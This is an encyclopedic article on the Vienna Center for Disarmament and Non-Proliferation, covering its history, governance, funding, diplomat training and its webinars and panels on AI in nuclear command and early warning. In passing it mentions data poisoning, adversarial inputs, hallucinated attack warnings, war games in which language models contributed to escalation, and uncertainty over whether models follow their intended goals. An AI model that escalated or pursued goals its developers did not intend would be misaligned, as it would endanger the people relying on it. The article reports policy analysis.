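# The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and its work on AI and nuclear risk

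## The Center's founding, operation, funding and training of diplomats

The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, or the Center) is a non-governmental organisation that studies nuclear weapons policy, trains diplomats in it and hosts discussions among governments, international bodies and outside experts. It was founded in 2010 on the initiative of Austria's foreign ministry. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), a research centre based in Monterey, California, operates it as part of Middlebury College in Vermont. Most of the Center's work concerns treaties and inspections. Since 2021 it has also held events and published research on artificial intelligence (AI) as it relates to states' nuclear arsenals and to the protection of nuclear plants and materials.

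### The treaty, the city and two kinds of nuclear risk

Most of the diplomacy that the Center teaches concerns the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states. Diplomats call these five the P5, or sometimes the N5. The five undertook to pursue negotiations on disarmament. All other parties renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, but kept their right to civil nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so the P5 are not the only states with nuclear weapons. The parties review the treaty at periodic conferences, most recently in April and May 2026. Since 2009 the P5 have also consulted among themselves in what they call the P5 process.

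Vienna matters because international nuclear inspectors are based there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), headquartered in the city, runs safeguards, the system of accounting and inspection used to check whether states divert civil nuclear material to weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, operates a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, has a branch in the city, and its local partners include the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports.

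Arms control concerns the weapons that states own, which treaties may limit and inspectors may count. A closely related subject is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. Nuclear security, a separate field, means preventing the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities, whether by intruders, hackers or disloyal employees. Foreign and defence ministries deal with arsenals, while regulators and plant operators do most of the work of nuclear security. In arms control and NC3, the worry about AI is how software might affect the warning that reaches a president in a crisis. In nuclear security, the questions are whether an operator should rely on software to guard a reactor and what an attacker could do with the same tools.

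### From an Austrian initiative to an opening

At the 2010 NPT Review Conference, the Austrian government launched an initiative to strengthen the role of Vienna and civil society in disarmament diplomacy. An archived Austrian information page, *Vienna Centre for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, attributes the initiative to Michael Spindelegger, then foreign minister. At the Center's 15th-anniversary reception in March 2026, Austria's current foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, traced the Center's origins to this initiative (VCDNP, 2026).

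The ministry received applications from many institutions to be its partner in running the new body, and on 27 October 2010 it announced that it had selected CNS. VCDNP's *CNS and the Austrian Foreign Ministry launch the Vienna Center for Disarmament* (2010) attributes the choice to CNS's leadership in the field and its shared vision for the Center. Spindelegger spoke of giving civil society a strong voice. Leonard Spector, then a deputy director of CNS, said that being close to the IAEA and the CTBTO would let CNS contribute to nuclear verification, and that Vienna would suit working groups on US-Russian, European and Middle Eastern nuclear affairs. Both partners also stressed educating the public, especially young people, but the activity that the Center came to call its flagship was a course for officials.

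Austria granted the Center the status of an international non-governmental organisation on 23 December 2010, and the Center opened on 25 February 2011 with a ceremony at the foreign ministry. The heads of the IAEA and the CTBTO attended. According to VCDNP's *New Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Managed by CNS Opens in Vienna* (2011), the day began with a panel on what civil society could do for the NPT, and the speakers included the chairs of the 1995 and 2010 review conferences. The Center took offices in the Andromeda Tower, next to the UN complex. In June 2016 the ministry also granted it the legal status of a "quasi-international organization".

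### Who decides what

CNS, in California, and Middlebury College, in Vermont, hold authority over the Center. Under VCDNP's *Governing Statute of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2026), the director of CNS appoints and directs the Center's executive director. The executive director manages daily work and represents the Center to outsiders, but needs approval from CNS and Middlebury to enter into contracts. The Center's staff are employees, interns or contractors of Middlebury College, which also keeps the accounts and designates the auditor.

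An advisory board offers guidance on the programme. The CNS director chairs it, and the Austrian foreign ministry's director for disarmament, or a representative, has a seat. The statute gives the board no power to hire or dismiss anyone. Austria cannot veto changes to the statute, which Middlebury College, its Monterey institute and CNS can amend by mutual agreement after consulting the ministry. The same three can dissolve the Center by mutual consent, in which case the ministry would get back the furniture and equipment it initially supplied. According to the archived Austrian page, the ministry receives a yearly report and monitors the Center's legal and financial affairs.

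The Center's supporters often praise its independence. At the anniversary reception, Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, linked its non-governmental status to its ability to host discussions that governments find hard to hold themselves. Under the statute, no government has a vote over the Center's staff or research. But the Center is not independent of CNS, and it is legally an operational unit of an American non-profit. It is unclear from the statute whether Russian or Chinese diplomats regard such a unit as neutral ground. China's ambassador Li Song did speak on a panel at the Center's course in March 2026, which is at least evidence of a willingness to appear.

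### The people

Elena Sokova, who began her career in the Soviet and then Russian foreign ministry, was the Center's first executive director, from 2011 to 2015. She then went to CNS as deputy director and returned to lead the Center in June 2019, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*. Laura Rockwood, who had spent 28 years at the IAEA and was its senior legal adviser on safeguards, ran the Center in between and is now a senior fellow there. In late 2026, Sokova was still executive director, and William Potter, who founded CNS, still directed it.

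Four of Sokova's colleagues do most of the AI work. Nikolai Sokov, a senior fellow, served in the Soviet and then Russian foreign ministry from 1987 to 1992. He helped negotiate the INF treaty, which banned a class of missiles, and the first two START treaties on strategic weapons. His current period at the Center began in 2019, according to VCDNP's *Dr. Nikolai Sokov*. Noah Mayhew, a senior research associate, joined in 2018 and works on safeguards, arms control and US-Russian relations. He now also manages programmes and outreach.

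Sarah Case Lackner and Mara Zarka came to AI from nuclear security. Case Lackner, a physicist, advised the US State Department and then worked in the IAEA's nuclear security division before joining the Center in September 2023. She was still a senior fellow in January 2026, but VCDNP's *Dr. Sarah Case Lackner* now lists her as director of the Emerging Technologies Programme. Zarka joined in 2013 as an administrative assistant and events coordinator, and VCDNP's *Mara Zarka* now lists her as a research associate and project manager. She also manages the Center's projects for the EU consortium.

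None of the four biographies mentions training in computer science. The four are nuclear specialists who took up AI as it reached their field, and the Center has commissioned papers from outside experts in AI and cyber security for technical depth. This is a sensible division of labour for a small organisation, but it means the Center has more authority on what a nuclear regulator or negotiator needs than on what an AI model can do.

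### Money

Grants and contributions fund the Center. Its statute allows it to accept them from foundations, governments, international organisations, private individuals and companies. At the anniversary, Sokova thanked the Carnegie Corporation of New York, an American foundation, the European Union and thirteen governments: Austria, Canada, Finland, Germany, Japan, Malta, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. She gave no amounts. Britain and the United States were the only P5 members she listed.

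The Carnegie Corporation of New York has been the Center's steadiest private backer. Its grants database lists a four-year grant made in June 2013 and two-year grants made in 2017, 2019, 2021, 2023 and June 2025. Middlebury's *Center for Nonproliferation Studies Receives $2 Million Grant from Carnegie Corporation* announced the first, a $2 million matching grant, which requires the recipient to raise money elsewhere as well. An undated Carnegie list of awards also shows $1,050,000 over 24 months, which must be either the 2023 or the 2025 grant. From 2017 to 2021, Carnegie's stated reasons for the grants emphasized bringing ideas to an IAEA whose duties exceeded its funding. In 2023 and 2025 they emphasized low-income states that cannot train their own diplomats, and the 2025 description adds rapidly advancing technologies to the list of strains on the treaties.

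Canada funds work much closer to AI. Global Affairs Canada's *Emerging technologies and nuclear security of materials, facilities and activities* records a contribution of 1,471,086 Canadian dollars from November 2025 to July 2028 for workshops, seminars and expert papers with recommendations for regulators. Spread evenly, that is about 540,000 Canadian dollars a year. The Carnegie grant of $1,050,000 comes to 525,000 US dollars a year, so a single project on emerging technologies now provides funding on a similar scale to the Center's main foundation support. The legal recipient of the Canadian contribution is the "President and Fellows of Middlebury College", and Carnegie also lists its grants for the Center under the college's name.

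The Center receives part of its European funding through the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a group of research institutes that works with the EU on these subjects. The Center is one of the six think tanks that lead the consortium. Austria, the Netherlands and Carnegie support the Center's training of diplomats.

### Middlebury's withdrawal from Monterey

The Center depends heavily on Middlebury College, which exposes it to the college's troubles. On 27 August 2025 Middlebury's trustees voted to end the residential graduate programmes at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the Monterey campus where CNS developed. In *Middlebury to conclude graduate programs in Monterey, California*, the college's president, Ian Baucom, said the decision was purely financial, because enrolment had dropped steeply after the pandemic and the programmes had run large deficits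 for several years. The trustees exempted self-sustaining research centres and named CNS as one that would continue, in Monterey, Washington, Vermont and Vienna.

Later events fit that promise. In August 2026 Middlebury announced that Soka University of America had signed an agreement to buy the campus and would continue many of the degree programmes. Middlebury has kept CNS, including its Vienna office, out of the transfer. *Message to the Middlebury Community from CNS Director Dr. William C. Potter* (Potter, 2026), dated 8 September 2026, marks the opening of a CNS office on the Vermont campus and lists Vienna among the existing offices. It also describes CNS as a leader in analysing how AI bears on weapons of mass destruction.

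The Center's operator survives, and there is no sign of a plan to close the Vienna office. The Center's statute requires the Monterey institute's consent for any amendment or dissolution, and prescribes the institute's hiring procedures for the Center's staff. Middlebury is winding that institute down, and Soka is taking over its old name, the Monterey Institute of International Studies, so the founders will presumably have to revise the statute. Grants matter more than before because Middlebury spared the centres that fund themselves, and the current two-year Carnegie grant runs out in June 2027, just as the Monterey programmes end.

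### Training

The Center's main course lasts five days and runs twice a year. It began with a pilot in September 2011. The Sloan Foundation (2011), an American research funder, then gave $149,063 to expand it. The plan was for each course to take at least 20 people, at least 70 percent of them from Non-Aligned countries, the large bloc of mostly developing states outside the main military alliances. According to VCDNP, by September 2021 the Center had held 21 courses and trained 550 diplomats and practitioners, 73 percent of them from developing countries. That share is close to the 70 percent target, although "developing" and "Non-Aligned" countries are not quite the same group.

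Recent courses have been slightly smaller. The 30th, in September 2025, had 24 participants from 23 countries. VCDNP's *Fall 2025 Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Short Course* (2025) reports that two-thirds were women and 58 percent came from developing countries. The developing-country share is well below the average for the first decade, though in a class of 24 the gap amounts to only a few people. The 31st course, in March 2026, had 22 participants from 20 countries, and the 32nd, in September 2026, had 24 from 21. If the other courses since 2021 were of similar size, the total number of participants is now near 800.

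Applicants need a letter of endorsement from their employer, usually a ministry or mission. VCDNP's *Fall 2026 Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Short Course* (2026) lists tuition of 1,200 euros, with waivers for some participants from developing countries and help with flights and hotels for a few travelling from outside Vienna. The week covers the NPT and its review process, the newer treaty that bans nuclear weapons, safeguards, the history of arms control, nuclear security and the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Participants visit the IAEA and the CTBTO, and former students return to give advice on negotiating. One participant in 2025 valued the breadth because people from small missions cover several subjects at once. Such testimonials, which the Center selects and publishes itself, are the main public evidence of what the course achieves, since attendance figures show little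 about how participants later used what they learned.

Other courses serve narrower groups. The Center held its first course on nuclear security in February 2019 and one on safeguards that June, each with 20 participants. In January 2021, it began a short course for newly arrived ambassadors at the request of those already in Vienna, and 25 took part. The Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Advisory Council Chair participates in VCDNP Ambassadors Course* describes a later three-day edition.

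A mentorship programme, part of the EU consortium's Young Women and Next Generation Initiative, pairs women at the start of their careers with established specialists. Its fifth edition ended in May 2026, and the next runs from 15 September 2026 to 15 May 2027, according to the listings site Opportunities for Youth (2026). The programme's mentors and mentees attended the consortium's annual conference in the autumn. The Center also takes interns. One placement for summer 2026, open only to Japanese nationals, offered two to three months in Vienna with airfare and 1,000 euros a month, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks* (2026).

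AI has a smaller place in this teaching than the Center's recent research might suggest. None of the sessions listed for the 30th course, or for the 31st in VCDNP's *Spring 2026 Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Short Course* (2026), is about AI. The lists are incomplete, and a lecturer on safeguards or nuclear security may well bring it in, but it is not yet a standard topic like the NPT or the test ban. Technology is more visible in the Center's other courses and events. In February 2020 the Center taught a course for graduate students of information technology and engineering under the EU consortium, and a year later one for students of chemistry and biology. Unlike the diplomats' course, both taught weapons policy to people who already knew the technology. VCDNP reported that in 2026 it briefed diplomats from 23 countries in The Hague, again for the consortium, on subjects that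 included emerging technologies. AI was also on the agenda in March 2026, when more than 60 ambassadors, officials and experts gathered for the annual workshop, according to Vindobona's *Vienna as a Global Hub for Disarmament Diplomacy* (2026).

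## The 2021 and 2023 webinars on AI, deterrence and nuclear command

The Center's events on AI began in the autumn of 2021 with a webinar series on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response that the attacker would find unacceptable. The series centred on strategic stability, which a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) defines as the absence of any incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force (Su, Wan and colleagues, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, 2025).

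Stability in this sense depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after an attack. A government that expects enough of its missiles to survive can wait in a crisis. If it fears that a rival can find and destroy them, it has a reason to fire early or build more. Software that helps a navy track submarines can therefore weaken stability even if it has no connection to a nuclear weapon.

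### The 2021 series

The Center held six webinars, one every Wednesday from 29 September to 3 November 2021, with support from the Austrian foreign ministry. According to VCDNP's *Deterrence and Emerging Technologies (DET) Webinar Series* (2021), the aim was to explore how new technologies affect the stability of deterrence and whether some of them could help arms control.

Andrew Futter of the University of Leicester opened the series. Melissa Griffith of the Wilson Center, Oleg Shakirov of Russia's PIR Center and Beyza Unal of Chatham House then discussed deterrence in cyberspace. The third webinar covered AI in nuclear command. In the fourth, Austria's former disarmament director Thomas Hajnoczi, Frank Sauer and Laura Bruun discussed the law and ethics of AI on the battlefield. Dmitry Stefanovich, of the Institute of World Economy and International Relations in Moscow, spoke on hypersonic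 weapons and the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces. Alexander Graef, Veronika Bedenko and William Moon discussed new tools for transparency in the final webinar, held less than four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Futter made two points that apply directly to AI. He said that a technology's effect on deterrence often depends more on what rivals believe about it than on what it can do. He also said that leaders once had too little information and now have an abundance, including possible fake alerts, according to VCDNP's *Deterrence Stability and the 21st Century Technology Boom* (2021). VCDNP's *Deterrence in the Cyber Domain* (2021) reports Unal's view that nuclear command systems are all well protected from cyberattack, even those built decades ago, because their operators patch and modernise them. Outsiders can hardly check this, since states keep most details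 of these systems secret.

### Bode on fog, agency and slowness

On 13 October, Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen spoke about AI in situational awareness and in nuclear command systems (NC3). Situational awareness means knowing which forces are where and what they are doing. VCDNP's *Situational Awareness, Command, and Control* (2021) attributes the arguments to the two speakers and adds no conclusion from the Center.

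Commanders have always worked in a "fog of war", unsure of what is happening around them. Bode said militaries hope AI will reduce this uncertainty and give commanders more control by sorting sensor data and identifying enemies. She objected that the software creates an "algorithmic fog of war" of its own. Her objection was not that automation is new, since by her account forms of AI entered targeting as early as the 1960s.

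Some of this fog comes from technical weaknesses. A model may have absorbed a bias from its training data, or an enemy may feed it inputs designed to fool it. These errors are hard to see because the output looks clear. An analyst can see that a satellite photograph is blurred, but a label reading "missile launcher" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear policy specialist, gives a similar example in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). A green box reading "missile fueling identified" and a flashing red box reading "missile launch preparation detected" could describe the same event but would push a leader towards different decisions.

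The other part concerns human agency. Bode argued that AI narrows the human role in decisions, whereas militaries tend to treat it as a tool that improves decisions and leaves that role unchanged. If software selects the data and options an officer sees, the officer still decides, but within limits the software has set. This is a problem for any policy that relies on a "human in the loop", a person who must take or approve the decision, because an officer can satisfy that requirement while contributing very little judgement.

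Bode also rejected the idea that weapons will inevitably use more and more AI, because policymakers decide whether to adopt it. She added that no specific international law governed military AI. Governments have since made mostly political commitments on AI in nuclear weapons, such as the blueprint from a 2024 summit on military AI, which calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions.

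She argued that armies want fast systems because reacting first wins engagements, but that in a confrontation between nuclear powers, slow human decisions leave time to check a report, telephone the other side or think again. A panellist at a Washington roundtable in February 2026 made the same case, saying that delay can calm a crisis, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

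However, slowness helps only a state that has time to wait. Su and colleagues cite the conflict of May 2025, in which India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. A state cannot deliberate in that time. It can automate the judgement, or arrange its forces to survive a hit so that no one has to decide before impact. Bode's argument therefore applies to how states deploy their missiles as much as to how they use software.

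### Johnson on inadvertent nuclear use

Johnson discussed inadvertent nuclear use, in which a crisis ends in a nuclear strike that neither side set out to launch. Like Futter, he started from perception, and said that much depends on how far AI changes a country's view of the balance of power. A government that believes it is falling behind may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

Machine speed could then turn a misunderstanding into a crisis. Suppose two rivals both use software to detect and respond to threats. One system reacts to a movement, the other reacts to that reaction, and several steps pass before any leader has understood the first. Neither side knows how much of the other's behaviour comes from people, so an automatic move can look deliberate. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop in February 2025 raised a related worry, that states may assume the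 worst and believe a rival has connected its warning system directly to its missiles.

Automation bias, the human tendency to trust a machine's output more than its record warrants, would make matters worse. In a paper for the same workshop, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, noted that people rely on technology more under time pressure, and a nuclear alert allows very little time. He also noted the opposite error, in which sceptical officers ignore a useful warning.

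Disinformation could mislead leaders directly. Johnson said that leaders now receive far more material, including satellite images, 3D models and geospatial data, which creates new opportunities for manipulation in a crisis. Recent events support this mechanism better than any of his others. Su and colleagues point to the AI-generated deepfakes that spread during the India–Pakistan conflict, which were dangerous even without AI inside any nuclear weapon system.

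Finally, Johnson argued that non-state actors with AI tools could set off events that draw two nuclear-armed states into conflict. A group might, for instance, forge evidence of an attack and let the victim blame its rival. American and Chinese experts have discussed the similar danger of third parties using cyber operations to try to provoke a war. So far the evidence for this mechanism consists of scenarios, and Johnson called it only plausible.

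Most of his remedies were familiar from arms control. In his view, states should make nuclear weapons safer, protect the systems around them, update command procedures and plan to contain the effects of errors. They should also adapt arms control and verification, and talk to one another about what they are doing. He wanted them to start before the technology matured.

### Why most alarms can be false

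A calculation shows why automation bias is so dangerous in early warning. The numbers are invented for illustration and come from none of the speakers. Suppose that a system checks for an attack once a minute, never misses a real one, and raises a false alarm in only one quiet minute in a million. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the system produces about 0.53 false alarms a year, or 53 in a century. Suppose also that one real attack occurs in that century. The chance that a given alarm is genuine is then:

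real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms) = 1 ÷ (1 + 53) ≈ 2 percent

About 98 percent of the alarms are false, although the system raises a false alarm only once in a million minutes without an attack. An officer who knows the error rate and concludes that an alarm is almost certainly real has confused the chance of an alarm when there is no attack, which is tiny, with the chance that there is no attack when an alarm sounds, which is very high because attacks are so rare. Even a system with a tenth of the error rate would give about five false alarms for every real one.

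The result can reverse when the risk of attack is higher. On a day when that risk is 1 percent, the same system would produce 0.0014 false alarms on average, and an alarm would be genuine about 87 percent of the time. An officer therefore needs to understand the political situation as well as the machine's reading.

A second, independent sensor also helps a great deal. If it wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in a thousand, both sensors would report the same false alarm about once in 1,900 years. But the gain depends on the sensors failing for different reasons, and software that merges their data into a single result could introduce an error that affects both.

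The best-known real case is that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when the partly automated Oko warning system reported several incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and did not report an attack. It is doubtful whether an officer with a more impressive system and less time to decide would do the same.

### The 2023 webinar and the role of companies

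The Center held another webinar on the subject on 16 March 2023 with the International Affairs Institute (IAI), an Italian research institute, and support from the EU consortium. The event was meant for students and young specialists, and more than 100 people attended. Elena Sokova, who moderated, said that the nuclear policy community still had little understanding of AI. The speaker was Marina Favaro, a senior policy analyst at the AI company Anthropic, who spoke in a personal capacity.

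Favaro ranked information operations as the greatest technological concern, according to VCDNP's *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An adversary could flood the people in a nuclear chain of command with material or shift what they believe. She also warned that AI could combine data on the types and locations of nuclear weapons and so threaten second-strike capability. The other risks she listed were automation bias and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

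She gave more attention to AI's benefits than the summary of the 2021 session does. She said AI could monitor large numbers of sources for intelligence analysts and help diplomats find common ground between parties and communicate with more empathy. She feared that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could assemble public facts into something that ought to be highly classified, and she said their accuracy needed to improve. Models have improved greatly since then, but accuracy is only part of the problem in a nuclear crisis. Su and colleagues note that there have been too few such crises to train a model on, and that several studies and war games found that language models could contribute to escalation.

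Favaro also discussed what private companies could do to develop standards and norms. She described a gap between technical experts and policymakers, and said that academics lacked the resources to work with the most advanced systems. As an employee of an AI company, she had an interest in this question even when speaking personally, but later discussions support her description. Participants in the 2026 roundtable said that policymakers often do not understand the models and that developers often do not understand nuclear operations. They thought companies should set voluntary limits, such as refusing to let their systems hold launch authority, but did not consider industry efforts sufficient by themselves.

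Companies have also moved closer to nuclear work since Favaro spoke. Saalman (2026) reports in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that OpenAI announced in January 2025 that up to 15,000 scientists at American national laboratories would use its models for purposes including nuclear weapons security. Anthropic has worked with the US agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile on a tool to detect harmful conversations about nuclear technology. These firms now supply governments and may also write the rules.

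### What states are known to use

The best-documented uses are American and fairly modest. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States uses older, rule-based AI to combine data for early warning, and that its military has used narrow AI tools on signals intelligence for years. Machine learning also does much of the first sorting of the satellite images that American targeting relies on. There is no clear public evidence of generative AI in American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and much of that system is too old to run it.

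General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", while keeping a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use. He also asked for data scientists and better platforms, which suggests that much of this work had yet to be done.

The evidence is weaker for China and India. Saalman draws on technical, media and industry reports because neither government says much, and many of her entries are inferences. China's H-6N bomber, for example, "may have some level of AI inclusion". Su and colleagues state that nobody has yet directly linked AI to states' efforts to gain the ability to launch on warning, meaning before incoming warheads land. Johnson's exchange between two automated systems therefore remains hypothetical for nuclear command.

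The Soviet Union, however, set a precedent for delegating to a machine. It built Perimetr, a semi-automated system that, once activated and under certain conditions, would enable a nuclear launch without further action by the leadership. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, explains in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable that Soviet leaders had no clear line of succession and did not trust their officers enough to delegate to them. A modern leader in the same position might find AI attractive.

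Long also makes the most careful case for using AI. He sees little risk and clear benefit in using it for maintenance, logistics and restoring damaged communications. In early warning, he argues, AI could compare sensor readings with records of past missile launches and judge an attack faster. He accepts that AI could raise a false alarm, but thinks the added risk is "likely modest" compared with that of the present semi-automated system. This is the right comparison, since the existing system also makes mistakes and past launches provide data to learn from. But he gives no figures, and as the calculation above shows, a small change in the error rate can matter a lot. He is far more cautious about AI that advises a president, and places AI that makes the decision itself at the extreme end of the risk.

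Advocates also hope that faster analysis will give leaders more time to decide. Participants in the 2025 workshop thought it could instead leave them less time, because getting an assessment instantly could encourage them to respond instantly. They pointed out that there are other ways to gain time, including changes of doctrine, and said they knew of no official American method for comparing those with AI.

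## The 2024 panel on AI and the five nuclear-weapon states, and the Center's part in the P5 process

In March 2024, the Center co-hosted a public panel on how the five nuclear-weapon states view AI in their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). If one state's warning software fails in a crisis, its rivals are also in danger. The five states could discuss this risk in the P5 process, their existing forum, in which the Center has no official part.

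### The P5 process since 2009

Britain's defence secretary suggested the P5 process in February 2008, and the five governments held their first conference in London in September 2009. They take turns chairing the conferences. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026) collects their statements, which deal with nuclear doctrines, the verification of disarmament, the nuclear test ban and ways to respond if a country leaves the NPT. In Washington in 2012, American officials showed the other four the communications centre that handles notifications under arms control agreements. China led a working group on a shared glossary of nuclear terms, which the five planned to submit to the 2015 Review Conference.

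The five regularly issued joint positions until 2016, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Editorial Preface* (2026). In their best-known statement, issued on 3 January 2022, they declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used in the 1980s. In *The Potential of the P5 Process* (2025), Thomas Countryman, a former US assistant secretary of state, reports that each of the five insisted on adding text that diluted the statement.

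After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following month, deputy ministers stopped meeting. Officials two levels lower met instead to discuss doctrine and risk reduction. Countryman wrote in March 2025 that these meetings had been the only meaningful contact between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts, and that some participants found them more substantive than the senior ones. One meeting, on nuclear doctrines, took place in Dubai on 4 December 2024 under China's chairmanship. China's short notice, *China Chaired a P5 meeting on Nuclear Doctrines* (2024), describes the discussion as candid but gives no details and does not mention AI. Britain took over the chair in September 2025 and convened two meetings before reporting to the 2026 Review Conference. It listed their subjects as doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and practical steps to reduce that risk.

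### What the Center has contributed

The Center has supported the official process indirectly, and there appears to be no public record of a meeting, paper or grant through which it did so directly. In February 2020, while officials of the five states met in London, Noah Mayhew spoke at a civil society conference on the process. He feared that tension between the United States and Russia would make the process less effective, according to VCDNP's *The P5 Process and the Future of Arms Control*. VCDNP's *Nuclear Risk Reduction and the Tenth NPT Review Conference* describes a webinar the Center held with Sweden's disarmament ambassador, who presented the work of 16 states without nuclear weapons.

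Nikolai Sokov has done the most work on the subject. In February 2025 he and four other specialists presented a report on updating Cold War methods of preventing escalation, the subject of VCDNP's *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (2025). VCDNP reported that at that year's preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, he argued that technical consultations on a new system should start without waiting for a political decision by the P5, so that governments would have solutions ready when they wanted them. He also wrote the chapter on Russia in *European and P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, a collection by Dall’Arche, Doyle and colleagues (2026). There is no sign that the five governments have adopted any of these ideas.

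Other organisations have worked more closely with the officials. The European Leadership Network (ELN, 2020) interviewed more than 60 officials and experts, took part in the official London conference and ran unofficial workshops with King's College London. Two earlier workshops, in October and November 2019, brought together experts and government officials from all five states to test proposals for the process, according to the ELN.

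The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, have run roundtables for experts from the five states since 2022. They consulted the American and Russian disarmament ambassadors before the March 2023 roundtable, according to the Strategic Foresight Group's *P5 Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction*. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts’ Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023) records that in December the experts discussed adding AI to the official P5 agenda and issuing a joint declaration that a human will always remain in the loop. A year later, one of the experts' observations was that military systems, especially nuclear ones, should not use neural networks, the technology behind nearly all recent AI, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and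 Nuclear Command* (2025). The organisers stress that this was not a consensus. The Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risk, supports the series.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) also gathered 14 senior experts from the five states in Montreux in 2023 to compare their views of nuclear risk, according to its *Nuclear Risks* (2025). The Center has not publicly held a comparable meeting. It has hosted events and commented on the P5 process, while others run the sustained dialogues.

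### The report behind the panel

The Center and ELN held their panel on 21 March 2024 to present a report by Alice Saltini, then at ELN. Elena Sokova moderated. The report, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini 2023), drew on four commissioned surveys of Chinese, French, Russian and British writing and two workshops. At the second workshop, participants played through crises in which they believed an adversary had put AI into its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools. Many preferred traditional systems to AI for early warning and even for data analysis. Participants tended to trust AI's advice when it matched what they already believed, and younger participants trusted it more readily. Saltini gives no figures, so these findings are impressions from an exercise.

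At the panel she named four weaknesses of advanced AI, according to VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024). It can "hallucinate", which in this setting could mean reporting an attack that is not happening. Its reasoning is opaque. It gives hackers new ways to expose or alter military data. Developers cannot be sure that it will follow the goals and values they intend. Her criticism applied to deep learning, above all large language models, not to the rule-based software that has been part of NC3 since the Cold War.

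Her report rates uses of AI by the impact of a failure: low for monitoring the health of equipment, moderate for analysing sensor data, high for suggesting courses of action in a crisis, and very high for autonomous retaliation. To rank the danger, an assessor would combine this rating with the degree of automation and with properties of the model such as its transparency and reliability. The checklist is useful, but it has no scores or weights, so two governments could apply it to the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

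Saltini's report called for a P5 moratorium on putting the riskiest models into the most sensitive parts of NC3 until the models become "entirely interpretable" and their technical risks are solved. At the panel she set an easier condition, that states first agree on a framework for assessing the risks and test it rigorously. Governments could meet that condition by negotiating, but they might never meet the one in the report. In a later brief, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) states that no technique can make large models interpretable without some loss of performance. The brief recommends thresholds instead of a moratorium, on the principle that an AI failure must never lead to catastrophe. By then she had become a non-resident expert at CNS, and the EU consortium that the Center helps to lead had commissioned the brief for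 a seminar.

### How the speakers described each state

None of the panellists represented a government, and much of what they presented was their reading of official papers and of debate among experts.

Saltini described British policy as both cautious and competitive. Britain stresses safety, law and ethics, but also sees military AI as necessary to keep adversaries from gaining an advantage. It favours using AI to support decisions and has ruled out fully autonomous decision-making.

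Fei Su of SIPRI said that Chinese writing on AI in NC3 had surged since 2017. It covers early warning, decision support, targeting and more autonomous nuclear strikes. Chinese authors also worry about unreliable systems and strategic miscalculation. Su found a consensus among Chinese experts that AI should only assist and humans should make the final decision. At the time, the Chinese government's statements on human control did not specifically mention nuclear weapons.

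Héloïse Fayet of the French Institute of International Relations said that French officials considered the technology too new to predict its effects. French think tanks agreed that France should keep AI out of its NC3. They were less sure how France should protect its deterrent if adversaries adopted it. The two main concerns were AI's effect on launch on warning and the improvement in detection.

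Oleg Shakirov, who had also spoken in the Center's 2021 series, said that Russia had no formal document on how it would use military AI. Russian specialists were interested in using it for routine maintenance of nuclear forces and for security. They accepted some automation in early warning but believed that people must remain part of the decision. Shakirov also objected to discussing the technology apart from the political conflict around it.

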